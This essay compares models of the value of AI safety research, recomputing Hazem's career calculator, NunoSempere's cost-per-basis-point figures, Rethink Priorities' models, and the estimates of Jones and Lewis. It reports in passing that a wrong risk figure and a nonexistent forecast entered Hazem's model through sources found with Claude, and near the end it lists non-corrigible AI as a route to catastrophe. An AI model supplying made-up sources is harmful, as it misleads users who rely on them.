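Another reason Taylor used an average is that a few researchers may do most of the important work, and people often cannot tell in advance whether they will be among them. If one researcher in ten produces 91 units of progress and the other nine produce 1 each, the typical researcher contributes 1 unit but a randomly chosen newcomer can expect to contribute 10. This justifies using the mean instead of the median, but the estimate must still allow for diminishing returns. Taylor added a correction based on users' estimates of how much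 worse a field half the size would do.

The commenter had proposed a different correction, in which each doubling of cumulative effort removes a fixed share of the risk. The commenter wrote that the results would be similar to Taylor's but a bit smaller if each doubling reduced the risk by 5–10% in relative terms, but gave no evidence for that figure.

Four years later, Hazem made 5% per doubling the default in a new calculator, reporting that a commenter had "suggested" 5–10%. Hazem says that nobody has measured this input and that it deserves the least confidence of all the inputs. A range that began as an illustration in a comment now determines the result of a published model, and someone who sees only the calculator could mistake it for a research finding.

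Cotton-Barratt's model can help judge whether 5% is reasonable. If failure to solve alignment in time accounts for all the risk, a 5% reduction per doubling fits a problem with about 20 doublings to go, which might take up to a million times the effort so far. A 10% reduction fits a problem with ten doublings to go, or about a thousand times the effort so far. Both are more pessimistic than the example with an upper limit of 1,000,000 researcher-years, where the next doubling is worth 16.5%. Someone could also arrive at 5% by thinking that alignment is fairly easy to solve but most of the risk comes from developers who would not use the solution.

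Anyone unsure which of these views is right should average over them. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* points out that a modeller who does not know how tractable a problem is can only estimate the marginal impact of work on it. If reductions of 1%, 5% and 20% per doubling seem equally likely, the mean is 8.7%, and a model that uses the middle value understates the expected benefit by about 40%.

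### Hazem's model of one career

Hazem was a first-year university student choosing between safety research and starting a company to earn money for charity. The model, built with help from the language model Claude Opus 4.6, therefore expresses the value of a safety career as an equivalent donation to the charities recommended by GiveWell, an organisation that looks for cheap ways to save lives. He meant the inputs to be cautious so that the answer would be a lower limit.

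| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of AI catastrophe | 0.75% | Credited to the forecasting group Samotsvety |
| Relative reduction per doubling of effort | 5% | The comment on Taylor's model |
| Length of career | 3.6 years | Graduation in May 2029, AGI in about 2033 |
| Career adjusted for productivity | 1.7 researcher-years | Publication data from Norwegian universities |
| Total effort of the field | 15,000 researcher-years | Rough estimate; the field has about 1,100 people now |
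| Share of the work that nobody else would have done | 30% | Judgement |
| People at stake | 90 billion | Current population and expected future births |
| Cost of saving a life by donating | $4,000 | GiveWell's range of $3,000–5,500 |
| Share of a donation's value that survives the arrival of AGI | 74% | Three scenarios |

The career is short because the model assumes that safety work stops mattering once AGI arrives. Adjusting for productivity shortens it further. In the Norwegian data, the less productive half of researchers produced 15% of the output, or 0.3 times the average per person. Hazem multiplies the first two years of a career by 0.3, the next two by 0.7 and any later years by 0.8. Two years at 0.3 and 1.6 years at 0.7 add up to about 1.7 years at average productivity.

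The 30% allows for replaceability, the chance that someone equally good would have taken the same job. If replacement were certain, the new researcher would add nothing. Hazem argues that it is not certain because applications to MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, are growing 1.8-fold a year while the number of working researchers grows only 1.25-fold.

Those growth rates could equally support the opposite conclusion. After three years at these rates, there would be three times as many applicants for each working researcher, so an employer who lost one candidate could more easily hire another. The figures suggest low replaceability only if most of the extra applicants are not good enough to hire. Hazem calls the 30% a judgement and doubts that anyone can measure it. Changing it could multiply the model's estimate of a person's value by at most 3.3, if nobody could replace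 them, or reduce it to zero, if others would fully replace them.

To estimate the number of people at stake, Hazem assumes 3.3 billion births per generation and a 2% chance in each generation that humanity ends for reasons unrelated to AI. That gives 165 billion expected future births. Hazem halves this because an AI catastrophe might not be permanent, then adds today's population, for a total of about 90 billion.

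The last input lowers the value of donations, because a child saved today might have lived anyway if AGI soon ends poverty and disease, or might die soon afterwards in a catastrophe. The model assigns a 71.3% chance that AGI has not arrived, in which case a donation keeps its full value, and a 28.5% chance that it has arrived and gone well, in which case the donation keeps 10%. The remaining 0.2% is the chance of catastrophe, in which almost all the value is lost. On average, a donation therefore keeps 74% of its value.

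Hazem's result is $13.6 million for the whole career. Dividing that by 74% gives $18.4 million, the amount a person would have to donate to do as much good. Spread over 3.6 years, that is $5.1 million a year.

### Recomputing the result

The published inputs lead to a smaller number. The steps are:

1. Adding 1.7 researcher-years to 15,000 is about 0.016% of a doubling.
2. At 5% per doubling, this removes about 8 millionths of the risk.
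3. With a baseline of 0.75%, the absolute reduction is about 6 in 100 million.
4. Counting only the 30% that nobody else would have done leaves 1.8 in 100 million.
5. Multiplying by 90 billion people gives about 1,660 lives.
6. At $4,000 each, those lives are worth $6.6 million.

This figure of $6.6 million is about half the published $13.6 million. The later steps are consistent with one another, so the discrepancy must arise before them. Starting from $6.6 million, those steps give about $2.5 million a year instead of $5.1 million.

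Any one of several changes would remove most of the difference. A reduction of 10% per doubling gives $13.2 million, using all 3.6 calendar years without the productivity adjustment gives $14.0 million, and leaving out the 50% chance that the catastrophe is permanent gives $12.7 million. The published inputs do not show which of these, if any, is the cause.

One of the sensitivity figures is also wrong. Hazem says that cutting the reduction per doubling from 5% to 3% lowers the result to $1 million a year. The model is nearly proportional to this input, so the result should fall from $5.1 million to about $3.1 million.

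### The corrected risk

The largest error was in the first input, the 0.75% risk. In May 2026 a member of Samotsvety commented that the group's published estimate, from 2022, was 25%. Even the least worried member's forecast was higher than 0.75%. The January 2026 forecast of AGI by 2033 that Hazem cited did not exist either. The group's timeline forecast was from January 2023.

Hazem added a correction on 18 May but could not say where the 0.75% had come from. Hazem had been using Claude to find sources and had probably not checked the figure. The error was easy to miss because 0.75% fell between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the domain experts' 3%. Hazem left the rest of the post as it was, warned that other numbers might also be wrong, and now endorses the post only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply.

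The correct figure is 33 times higher. The career's value is proportional to the baseline risk, so the published $5.1 million a year would become about $170 million, and the recomputed $2.5 million would become about $83 million. The table shows the recomputed yearly value for four levels of risk and three sizes of reduction per doubling, with the other inputs unchanged.

| Baseline risk | 3% per doubling | 5% per doubling | 10% per doubling |
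|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% (tournament superforecasters) | $0.8 million | $1.3 million | $2.5 million |
| 0.75% (the mistaken figure) | $1.5 million | $2.5 million | $5.0 million |
| 3% (tournament domain experts) | $6.0 million | $9.9 million | $20 million |
| 25% (Samotsvety, 2022) | $50 million | $83 million | $165 million |

The baseline risk changes the result by a factor of 66 in this table, and the reduction per doubling by only 3.3. The second factor is small only because the values for the reduction per doubling come from one comment and one sceptical variant of it, so it doesn't show that this uncertainty is less important. People who study AI have given many different estimates of the baseline risk, and a similar survey about the effect of research might produce a range just as wide.

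A person who accepted the 25% would have to lower the reduction per doubling to 0.15% to recover the original result. Uncertainty about difficulty could hardly justify such a low value by itself, because that figure would mean the problem had more than 600 doublings left. The person would need another reason, such as believing that today's research is almost irrelevant to the systems that will be dangerous.

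The two inputs may also be related. Some people give a high baseline risk because they think alignment is very hard, and they should also give a low reduction per doubling. Few of them would accept the bottom right-hand cell of the table, which combines a high risk with highly productive research.

The top and third rows need another adjustment. The tournament's figures are for extinction, which is permanent by definition, but the model still discounts the number of people at stake for a 50% chance that the catastrophe is not permanent. Removing that discount raises the number from about 90 billion to 173 billion and nearly doubles the values in those rows.

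The Samotsvety member thought most of the other inputs looked reasonable, and had separately made an estimate close to what the calculator gives with the corrected risk. Other readers found gaps in the calculator's structure. Michael Dickens noted that it omits the possibility that safety research does harm. He also thought a comparison with other work on existential risk would be more useful, because people who give weight to future generations would be unlikely to choose global health charities anyway.

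### A second estimate from 2026

*Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research*, also from 2026, starts from the effect of the whole field. In its cautious version, 10,000 researchers work for 20 years and have a 1% chance of reducing the risk of extinction by 1%. In its middle version, 2,500 researchers work for five years and have a 50% chance of reducing the risk by 5%. There are 83 billion years of human life at stake in the cautious version and about 500 billion in the middle one.

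In the cautious case, multiplying these numbers and dividing by total researcher-years gives about 40 years of life saved per year of work, or roughly one life. In the middle case, it gives a million years of life, or 25,000 lives. If donations save one life per £2,500, a year of work in the middle case saves as many lives as donating £62.5 million.

Most of the gap comes from the assumed effect of the field, which is 0.01% in one case and 2.5% in the other. The calculation has no separate baseline risk, so these percentages are absolute reductions. If the 5% were instead a relative reduction of a 10% baseline risk, the middle result would be a tenth as large.

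The estimate has the flaw the commenter found in Taylor's model, because it divides the effect of the whole field by the number of people in it. If returns are logarithmic and effort has grown 30-fold since research began to help, the marginal researcher-year is worth a bit less than a third of the average, or about 7,400 lives in the middle case. This correction is much smaller than the difference between the two versions. The size of that difference supports the main argument of *Rethinking the Value of Working on AI Safety*, that nobody knows how effective this work is. The essay recommends that people spread their efforts across different worldviews, for example by earning money to donate.

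### What funders would pay to remove risk

Funders often state the effect of a grant as a cost per basis point, the price of lowering existential risk by a hundredth of a percentage point. NunoSempere collects several such figures. Linch, a forum user, estimated $100 million to $1 billion, based on a gut feeling about the grants available. Another user, Khorton, estimated $3.5 billion, based on what funders pay to save the lives of people alive now. Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy mentioned an estimate of $200 trillion for saving the world, which comes to $20 billion per basis point.

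The higher figures are mostly for judging whether reducing existential risk beats global health work, and the lower ones reflect what a funder with a limited budget should expect to pay. NunoSempere derives two limits for such a funder. The lower limit is all the money available for reducing existential risk, $3 billion to $15 billion, divided by a total existential risk of 7% to 30%, which gives an average of $5.4 million per basis point. If every grant did that well, funders could remove all the risk with the money they have, so NunoSempere would enthusiastically fund anything cheaper.

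The upper limit comes from an imagined project that employs 10 million to 100 million people for 5 to 50 years and reduces the risk from 100% to zero. This project costs about $3 billion per basis point of risk removed. NunoSempere would reject any project that costs more per basis point, because at a higher price even a mobilisation of that size could not eliminate the risk.

NunoSempere's Fermi estimate for technical AI safety research has a median of $27 million per basis point, which falls between the two limits. Its mean is $94 billion, because in a few simulated cases the research removes almost no risk and the cost per basis point becomes enormous. This mean is misleading. If $1 million has an equal chance of buying one basis point or a thousandth of one, the average cost is about $500 million per basis point, yet a funder who makes many such grants pays only about $2 million for each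 basis point removed. A funder should instead average the risk removed per dollar, and NunoSempere's own average of that quantity corresponds to $7.4 million per basis point.

One cost estimate in the collection contains a conversion error. NunoSempere reports that, under the default settings of a model by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, spending $8 billion to $20 billion removes 0.6% of existential risk, and converts this to $1.6 million to $4 million per basis point. A reduction of 0.6 percentage points is 60 basis points, so the cost should be $133 million to $333 million per basis point. The error is about as large as the gap between a project that NunoSempere would fund enthusiastically and one that would need careful comparison with others.

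Hazem's inputs can go on the same scale. If a researcher costs $100,000 a year, the 3.6-year career costs $360,000.

| Estimate | Cost per basis point |
|---|---|
| Lower limit, from all available funding | $5.4 million |
| Technical AI safety research, median | $27 million |
| Hazem's inputs with a 25% risk | $59 million |
| Linch's range | $100 million to $1 billion |
| Hazem's inputs with a 0.75% risk | $2.0 billion |
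| Upper limit, from a worldwide project | $3 billion |
| Break-even with GiveWell's charities, on Hazem's inputs | $36 billion |

With a risk of 0.75%, the career does 18 times as much good as donating its cost to GiveWell's charities, but it is an expensive way to reduce existential risk, close to the cost at which NunoSempere would reject it. With a risk of 25%, reducing existential risk this way costs about twice the median for technical research. The mistaken figure therefore did not change whether safety work beat global health charities in the model, but it would have mattered a great deal to a funder choosing among existential risk projects.

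The cost also depends on whom the money pays for. Hazem's new graduate produces less than half as much as the average researcher and is mostly replaceable. An average researcher whom nobody else would have hired removes about seven times as much risk per dollar, which lowers the cost to $8.3 million per basis point with a 25% risk and $277 million with a 0.75% risk. Several of Hazem's readers suggested that someone who planned to earn money and donate it should compare a safety career with paying other people to do safety research. If $100,000 a year pays for an equally good researcher who would otherwise leave the field, a donor can match the career by giving that amount each year, even if the same work is worth many millions in donations to GiveWell's charities.

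## Models that allow for safety work having no effect or doing harm

Taylor, Hazem and NunoSempere all assume that safety work lowers the risk by some amount. But a project may achieve nothing or even make a catastrophe more likely. Michael Dickens, who criticised Hazem's calculator for leaving out harm, had earlier helped build a model that allows for both outcomes. Rethink Priorities published it in 2023 as the cross-cause cost-effectiveness model.

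### How the Rethink Priorities model works

The model estimates how much good a donor does by spending $1,000 on global health, animal welfare or existential risk. For an existential risk project, the user enters the cost, the chance that the project has any effect, the chance that the effect is good, and the size of the effect. The user also sets the yearly risk of extinction in later periods and the number of future years to count. The default is 1,000 years, with a population no larger than the Earth can support.

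Users can enter a range for an uncertain input, and the model does 150,000 runs with values drawn at random from these ranges. Each run also randomly selects whether the project works, does nothing or backfires. The project has positive value only in runs where it prevents a disaster that would otherwise have happened, and negative value in runs where it causes one. Multiplying the benefit by the chance of success would give the same average, but it wouldn't show how often the project does nothing or does harm.

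For a large AI misalignment project costing at least $8 billion, the default chance of no effect is 97.3%. If there is an effect, it has a 70% chance of being good and a 30% chance of being bad. The project therefore has a 1.89% chance of lowering the risk and a 0.81% chance of raising it. The expected reduction in risk is:

*a* × *E* × [(1 − *b*) − *k* × *b*]

Here *a* is the chance of any effect, *E* is the reduction in risk if the project works, *b* is the share of effects that are bad, and *k* is the size of the harm relative to the benefit. According to one user's summary of the defaults, a backfire adds 30% as much risk as a success removes, so *k* is 0.3. The table assumes that *E* is 2 percentage points, a made-up figure within a range another user quoted from the model. The results are in basis points.

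| Share of effects that are bad | Harm 0.3 times the benefit | Harm equal to the benefit | Harm 3 times the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| 10% | 4.7 | 4.3 | 3.2 |
| 30% (default) | 3.3 | 2.2 | −1.1 |
| 50% | 1.9 | 0 | −5.4 |
| 70% | 0.5 | −2.2 | −9.7 |

The project stops being worthwhile when the share of bad effects reaches 1 / (1 + *k*), which is 77% in the first column of results, 50% in the second and 25% in the third. Lowering the chance of no effect from 97.3% to 90% would make every entry in the table 3.7 times as large, but it would not change this threshold or any of the signs. A better estimate of how often such projects achieve nothing therefore doesn't help a funder decide whether a project is good on balance.

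With the default settings, an $8 billion project removes 3.3 basis points of existential risk, at a cost of about $2.4 billion per basis point. NunoSempere would reject anything above about $3 billion per basis point. The much lower cost in NunoSempere's collection is based on a claim that the project removes 0.6% of existential risk, which is hard to reconcile with the defaults. With a 1.89% chance of success, each success would have to remove about 32 percentage points, even if backfires did no harm. If 0.6 points is instead what a success removes, the project costs at least $7 billion per basis point.

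### Why the average can change sign between runs

Rethink Priorities found that when users count a long future, the model's average swings between positive and negative each time they run it. This happens because the average depends on a small number of simulations. With a 2-point effect and equally large harms, the project would prevent extinction in about 57 of the 150,000 simulations and cause it in about 24.

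The future at stake also differs across those runs. Rethink Priorities explains in its discussion of the model that a 1% difference in the rate of population growth can have a huge effect over 50,000 years. One run can therefore outweigh all the others, and if the project backfires in that run, the average is negative. The result stabilizes after billions of runs.

This swing is sampling noise and doesn't show that the project's expected value is close to zero. One commenter suggested calculating the change in extinction risk exactly and using random runs only for the value of the future. The sign would then depend only on the inputs.

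The model assumes that its inputs are independent, and more runs would not fix that. Suppose the future is equally likely to be small, with a value of 1, or large, with a value of 1,000. If 30% of effects are bad in both cases and harms are as large as benefits, the average value per effect is about 200, before multiplying by the size of the change in risk. If instead 5% of effects are bad when the future is small and 55% when it is large, the overall share is still 30%, but the average is about −50. Rethink Priorities warns that such a link could make the value of existential risk work "massively negative", although it had no particular reason to expect one.

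### Are the defaults too pessimistic?

One commenter thought that more than $8 billion should buy far better than a 3% chance of success. They also objected to the default assumption that a small AI project reduces absolute risk by between 1 and 55 in a million.

Rethink Priorities replied that alignment might be so hard that no amount of money would be enough, or so easy that the project's money would not be needed. It added that even if alignment is hard but solvable, persuading companies and governments to adopt a solution could be extremely difficult. In the three-branch example, the project could on this view have an effect only in the effort-dependent branch, which has a probability of 35%. A 2.7% chance of any effect overall is then a 7.7% chance within that branch, which still seems low for a project of this size.

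Rethink Priorities also conceded that a few billion dollars would probably "shake things up", so a higher chance of some effect and a lower chance that the effect is good would be plausible. These two changes can almost cancel out. If the chance of any effect is 10%, 55% of effects are good, and harms are as large as benefits, the expected reduction is 2.0 basis points, compared with 2.2 under the defaults.

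The team had planned to publish well-supported defaults but could not agree on them, and it told users to put very little trust in the ones it chose. Another commenter replied that many users would adopt the defaults anyway. That concern is fair, since the reduction per doubling in Hazem's model came from a forum comment. The structure of the Rethink Priorities model is more useful than its numbers because users have to state a probability of harm.

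### How safety work could raise the risk

*Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) describes several ways in which alignment work could backfire. One is the "dangerous valley" problem, in which the work makes a system safe enough for a company to release but not safe enough for the release to benefit society. This can happen because the company does not pay for all the damage an accident causes.

For example, suppose a company would earn $1 billion from releasing a system and would lose $10 billion in an accident. Society would gain $2 billion from the release and lose $100 billion in an accident. With a 20% chance of an accident, the company would expect to lose $1 billion, so it does not release the system. If alignment work lowers the chance to 5%, the company expects a profit of $500 million and releases it, while society expects to lose $3 billion. Society benefits only if the chance falls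 below 2%. Between 2% and 10%, the company wants to release a system that society would be better off without.

The scientist Michael Nielsen made a broader version of this argument in 2023. He argued that practical alignment work speeds up the development of more dangerous AI systems by making AI more attractive to customers, investors and governments. Suppose the risk is 20%, and a project would lower it by a relative 3% but also bring highly capable AI forward by six months. If other researchers would have lowered the risk by a relative 5% in those six months, the project raises the risk to about 20.4%.

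The usual reply is that companies already have commercial reasons to make their products reliable, so outside funding for the same work speeds them up very little. If the project brings AI forward by only one month, the risk falls to about 19.6%. This reply also weakens the case for funding that work, since companies would have done most of it anyway. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* recommends that public-interest institutions focus on alignment work that reduces large-scale risks. A funder who follows this advice avoids part of Nielsen's objection, but work aimed at large-scale risks can still make a system easier to sell.

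Progress on alignment may also give false reassurance, leading people to skip precautions they would otherwise have taken. Suppose a new technique lowers the chance that a system is dangerous from 10% to 8%, but regulators who trust it become more willing to approve the system, raising the chance of its release from 50% to 70%. The chance that a dangerous system is released then rises from 5% to 5.6%, even though the technique works as its developers claim.

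*Safeguarding the Safeguards* also describes a "bad principal" problem, in which alignment does harm because the person who controls the system wants to misuse it. A model that counts only accidents would treat alignment work as purely beneficial.

Safety work can also take people and money away from better safety work. A grant can therefore do harm even if the project it funds is useful. If a researcher leaves work that removes 5 units of risk for a better-paid project that removes 3, the grant raises risk by 2 units. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2022 that the field had no way to recognise real progress. He expected a billion extra dollars to produce mostly noise, which would make the few useful results harder to find.

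Yudkowsky's argument is weaker for work whose results people can check, such as a monitoring method they can test on planted sabotage. It is also weaker if the grant brings in people who would otherwise have worked outside AI safety. But a funder who cannot judge the research has no good answer to the argument, and should not assume that a larger field is better.

None of these arguments measures the probability of harm, but together they make it hard to defend setting that probability to zero. If 30% of effects were bad and as large as the good ones, Hazem's result would fall by 60%. The recomputed value of a career with a 25% baseline risk would drop from $83 million to $33 million a year, still far more than most people could donate. The decision to do safety work would change only if harm were likely or large enough to make the average effect negative.

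### The 2026 model

In May 2026, Rethink Priorities launched a fund that divides donations among charities working on different causes (Rethink Priorities, 2026). The fund had used a new model to allocate more than $700,000 by the end of its first distribution (*Cross-Cause Fund our first distribution round*).

The 2026 model scores whole grant-making funds, including Longview Philanthropy's Frontier AI Fund, rather than single projects, as the 2023 model did. It still allows for grants that have no effect or do harm. The main additions are diminishing returns and a way to combine 14 worldviews, each with its own moral weights and attitude to risk.

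Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* acknowledges that the model handles diminishing returns by lowering a fund's overall effectiveness as it receives more money, without distinguishing whether later grants are less likely to succeed or more likely to backfire. With the 2023 defaults and equally large harms, successes add 3.8 basis points and backfires subtract 1.6. Halving the net effect leaves about 1.1 basis points. If later grants produce half as many successes but the same number of backfires, the net effect is about 0.3 basis points.

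### What risk aversion does to the ranking

Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* gives scores for a donor who cares only about humans, including those in the far future. A risk-neutral donor uses the expected value. An "upside-sceptical" donor gives much less weight to the most optimistic results, those above the 97.5th percentile. The scores use data from March 2026.

| Fund | Risk-neutral score | Upside-sceptical score |
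|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 1.12 × 10³¹ | −5.18 × 10²⁹ |
| Nuclear weapons policy | 1.11 × 10³¹ | −5.21 × 10²⁹ |
| AI | 1.10 × 10³⁰ | −2.71 × 10³¹ |
| GiveWell | 20,024 | 19,796 |

The risk-neutral donor ranks GiveWell last of the four, while the upside-sceptical donor ranks it first. The AI fund's score is positive for the risk-neutral donor but negative for the upside-sceptical donor, and about 25 times as large in magnitude.

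A fall that steep is possible only if the AI fund's risk-neutral score is a small difference between a much larger expected benefit and a much larger expected harm. Removing most of the benefit leaves an expected harm of roughly 2.7 × 10³¹, so the benefit must have been only slightly larger to give a risk-neutral score of 1.1 × 10³⁰. The fund's expected benefit therefore exceeds its expected harm by at most about 4%. For the biosecurity fund, the benefit could be as much as 23 times the harm. In this model, a small increase in the estimated chance that AI grants backfire would make the AI fund harmful in expectation, even for a risk-neutral donor.

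A donor can combine the two attitudes by averaging their scores, weighted by the credence each deserves. The AI fund's average becomes negative once the upside-sceptical view gets more than about 4% of the weight, while the biosecurity fund's stays positive until that view gets about 96%.

The upside-sceptical rule discounts the best results but counts the worst in full. In the 2023 example with equally large harms, the good outcomes all fall within the top 1.89% of results, and the rule removes more than 97% of their weight. This turns an expected reduction of 2.2 basis points into an expected increase of about 1.6. Applying the same discount to the worst results makes the total slightly positive again.

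A funder who distrusts extreme results because the simulations are unreliable should discount both the very good and the very bad ones. Discounting only the very good ones makes sense if the funder thinks modellers exaggerate benefits more than harms, or cares more about avoiding harm than doing good.

Risk aversion does not always count against safety work. The discussion of the 2026 launch lists three kinds that Rethink Priorities has studied:

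- Aversion to the worst outcomes gives extra weight to the worst states of the world. Extinction is one of them, so this attitude favours a project that lowers its probability overall.
- Difference-making risk aversion gives extra weight to the chance that one's own action achieves nothing or does harm.
- Ambiguity aversion is caution about actions whose possible results have unknown probabilities.

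The second attitude can reverse a choice between two safety projects. Suppose one is the large project with equally large harms, and the other removes 1 basis point in expectation and cannot backfire. A risk-neutral funder prefers the large project, which removes 2.2 basis points in expectation. A funder who counts harm double values the large project at 0.5 basis points and chooses the other. If harm counts more than about 2.3 times as much as benefit, the large project is worse than doing nothing.

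A good argument against giving that much weight to one's own role is that people at risk of extinction have no reason to care which funder caused or prevented it. If 1,000 funders each backed an independent project with the default chances and equally large effects, there would be about 19 successes and 8 backfires on average, and the chance of more backfires than successes would be under 2%. If every funder refused because its own project might do harm, everyone would be at greater risk.

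The argument depends on projects succeeding or failing independently. If safety work in general speeds up AI, as Nielsen argued, the projects will tend to fail together, and pooling many of them does little to protect funders. Rethink Priorities also notes that one bad intervention can damage related work, especially in policy.

### When no precise probability seems justified

Every calculation so far assigns a single number to the share of bad effects. Critics of precise probabilities argue that the evidence is too weak to justify one. A person might reasonably rule out 5% and 95% but have no reason to prefer 35% to 45%. These critics think the person should hold a range of probabilities, and that picking any single number within it would be arbitrary.

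If harms are as large as benefits and the share of bad effects could be anywhere from 20% to 60%, the large project's expected effect ranges from a reduction of 3.2 basis points to an increase of 1.1. The expected value could therefore be positive or negative, so the funder cannot use it to decide whether to go ahead. Using the midpoint of the range would give a small positive expected value, but the person had no evidence for the midpoint.

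The 2026 model has an input for this problem, which it calls "cluelessness": the possibility that a best guess about whether effects are good or bad is arbitrary. The input allows each worldview to discount or ignore effects in a given period. Five of the 14 worldviews, with 30% of the credence, give no weight to anything more than 100 years away. This limits how much the far future can dominate the result, but it does not settle whether safety work does more good than harm. Doubts about speeding up AI or reassuring regulators concern the risk of catastrophe within the next few decades, so ignoring later centuries reduces both the benefit and the harm without resolving which is larger.

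One common reply is that funders have to choose anyway, and every choice treats the share of bad effects as if it were above or below some threshold. This is true, but it doesn't show that the choice is well founded, since a funder could also choose by tossing a coin.

Many decisions don't require a precise probability. Suppose two versions of a research project would have the same unknown effect on the pace of AI, but one also includes an independent safety check worth 1 basis point. The version with the check is better wherever the true effect lies in the range of possible effects. A funder can also look for projects whose whole range is positive, such as safeguards that companies would not build themselves and that don't make a product more attractive.

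Learning about the sign can also be worthwhile without a precise probability. Suppose the share of bad effects is either 20% or 60%. A funder who could find out first would pay for the project only in the 20% case. If the two cases are equally likely, finding out raises the expected reduction from 1.1 to 1.6 basis points, before subtracting the cost of the research. The size of the gain depends on how likely each case is, but there is some gain unless one case is certain.

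These answers do not help a funder who must decide now whether to pay for a project that might help or do harm overall. The evidence may support either decision. The funder could reasonably fund a more clearly beneficial project instead, provided that it has been examined as closely for possible harm.

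## How the models price the catastrophe

A funder who is confident that a project lowers the risk still needs to estimate the loss it might prevent. The estimate depends on whose lives are included and on how the value of saving a life compares with the value of other uses of the money. Some models include only people alive today, while others add everyone who might live later, which can multiply the loss by thousands or millions.

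### The price of a 1% risk to living people

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, starts from the value of a life that American government agencies use when they judge safety rules, about $10 million. The figure applies to small changes in risk, so removing a 1 in 100,000 chance of death is worth $100. Jones, an economist at Stanford, then reasons as follows:

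- Removing a 1% chance of death is worth 1% of $10 million, or $100,000 per person.
- American GDP is about $85,000 per person, so this is more than a full year's output.
- If the risk falls within the next 20 years, the $100,000 can be spread over them. That comes to $5,000 a year, or 5.9% of GDP, which Jones rounds to 5%.

This calculation does not count future generations. Jones compares its result with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States, facing a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%, gave up about 4% of GDP.

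The 5% is the most that people should pay to remove the whole risk. If the money would remove only half of it, they should pay at most half as much. Jones therefore builds a formal model in which spending has diminishing returns. Slightly rearranged, its central assumption is:

remaining risk = *δ* × [(1 − *φ*) + *φ* × (1 − *ξ*)^(*sT*)]

Here *δ* is the risk without any spending, *φ* is the share of it that spending could remove, and *ξ* is the share of that removable part that a full year's GDP would eliminate. People spend a share *s* of GDP each year for *T* years. In the baseline case, *δ* is 1%, *φ* and *ξ* are both 50%, and *T* is 10. Spending then cannot remove half a percentage point of the risk, and each full year's worth of GDP spent halves what remains of the other half point.

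Jones finds that the best policy in this case is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Halving the initial risk lowers the best share to 8.3%, and doubling it raises the share to 23.2%. If money could remove only a fifth of the risk, the best share would be 5.9%. Counting one future generation as large as the present one raises the best share to 29.5%. More effective spending can lower the best share, which falls to 12.5% when spending a year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk instead of 50%, because less spending is needed.

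Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random, including a risk between 0% and 2%. The average answer was 8.1% of GDP. About a third of the runs gave zero, and 65% gave at least 1%.

These results do not fit the $10 million value of a life. Spending 15.8% of $85,000 for ten years costs about $134,000 per person. That spending reduces the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The formula still favours the spending because it compares the benefit of ten years of spending with the lost consumption of only one year.

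If all ten years count as a cost, the best amount to spend in the baseline case is zero. Spending becomes worthwhile only when the initial risk exceeds about 2.4%, and the published 15.8% is the best amount for a risk of 10%. The simulations use the same formula, so their results are also too high. The informal calculation does not have this problem because it divides the $100,000 by the number of years.

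A corrected answer of zero would still be a poor guide to policy, because it depends on the shape of the curve Jones chose. If world output is about $100 trillion a year, the formula implies that the first $1 billion removes about 7 millionths of the removable risk. At that rate, reducing risk by one basis point would cost nearly $3 trillion, a thousand times the price at which NunoSempere would reject a project.

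If each doubling of spending, starting from $1 billion, instead removes 5% of the risk, as in Hazem's calculator, the early doublings are very cheap. With Jones's 1% risk and value of life, and with every year's cost counted, the best amount to spend is about 0.5% of GDP a year for ten years. The case for large spending on behalf of living people still holds after the correction, but it depends on a guess about how much risk the first few billion dollars remove.

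### A cost per year of life

Lewis (2018), in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, approaches the same question from the cost side. A person-affecting view holds, roughly, that it is good to make people happy but not to create additional happy people. On this view, extinction is bad for those who die, but people who never come to exist lose nothing.

Lewis started with a population of 7.6 billion, an average age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5. If everyone died tomorrow, they would lose an average of 32.5 years each, or 247 billion years together. He then assumed a 1% risk of extinction this century from all causes, spread evenly at 1 in 10,000 a year. He borrowed a guess from a study of biological risks that spending $1 billion a year would reduce that risk by 1% in relative terms.

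Multiplying these round figures gives 247,000 years of life for each $1 billion, or about $4,000 per year of life. Lewis used ranges instead of single values and got 330,000 years per $1 billion, with a mean cost of $9,200 per year of life. But dividing $1 billion by 330,000 gives only about $3,000. The mean is probably higher because Lewis averaged a cost per unit, which also inflated NunoSempere's mean.

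At $9,200 per year of life, the project is cheap by the standards of American safety rules, since Jones's $10 million per life comes to about $250,000 for each of 40 remaining years. It is far more expensive than GiveWell's charities, which save a life for about $4,000, or $100 per year of life if the person lives another 40 years. Lewis concluded that reducing existential risk is a good buy on a person-affecting view but probably not the best one.

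Other people's inputs reverse that ranking. One commenter on Lewis's post suggested a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within 50 years, and guessed that an extra $1 billion of safety research would remove 1% of that risk. That works out at $125 per life, while Lewis's figures imply about $130,000, a thousand times more. The higher probability accounts for a factor of 10 and the cheaper reduction for a factor of 100, so most of the disagreement is about the cost of reducing the risk.

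The estimate also leaves out smaller disasters. Work that prevents an extinction-level pandemic would probably also prevent some that kill 100 million people, and another commenter thought counting these might raise the value tenfold. A strict person-affecting view, however, gives less weight to later dangers, because many of the people alive now will have died by then. Some of its supporters avoid this by counting whoever is alive when the disaster strikes. Carl Shulman, another commenter, pointed out that small changes today alter which people are later conceived, so supporters of this version have to care about the size of the future population rather than about particular people.

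### What a wealthy future adds to the loss

Jones and Lewis count the loss of roughly the lives that people lead now. But if AI went well, it might make everyone far richer, and a catastrophe would destroy that wealth too. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, include it in the loss. They imagine a benevolent planner who maximises human welfare over the whole future, giving less weight to later years. With a discount rate of 3%, welfare a century from now counts for about 5% as much as welfare today.

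Their scenarios branch at four points. Transformative AI, which can do all economically valuable work better than people, arrives with probability *p*₁. It takes over the main decisions with probability *p*₂, and its goals conflict with human welfare with probability *p*₃. If the goals are good at first, there is still a probability *p*₄ that the system is not corrigible, meaning that its goals cannot be corrected as circumstances change. Catastrophe comes by one of the last two routes:

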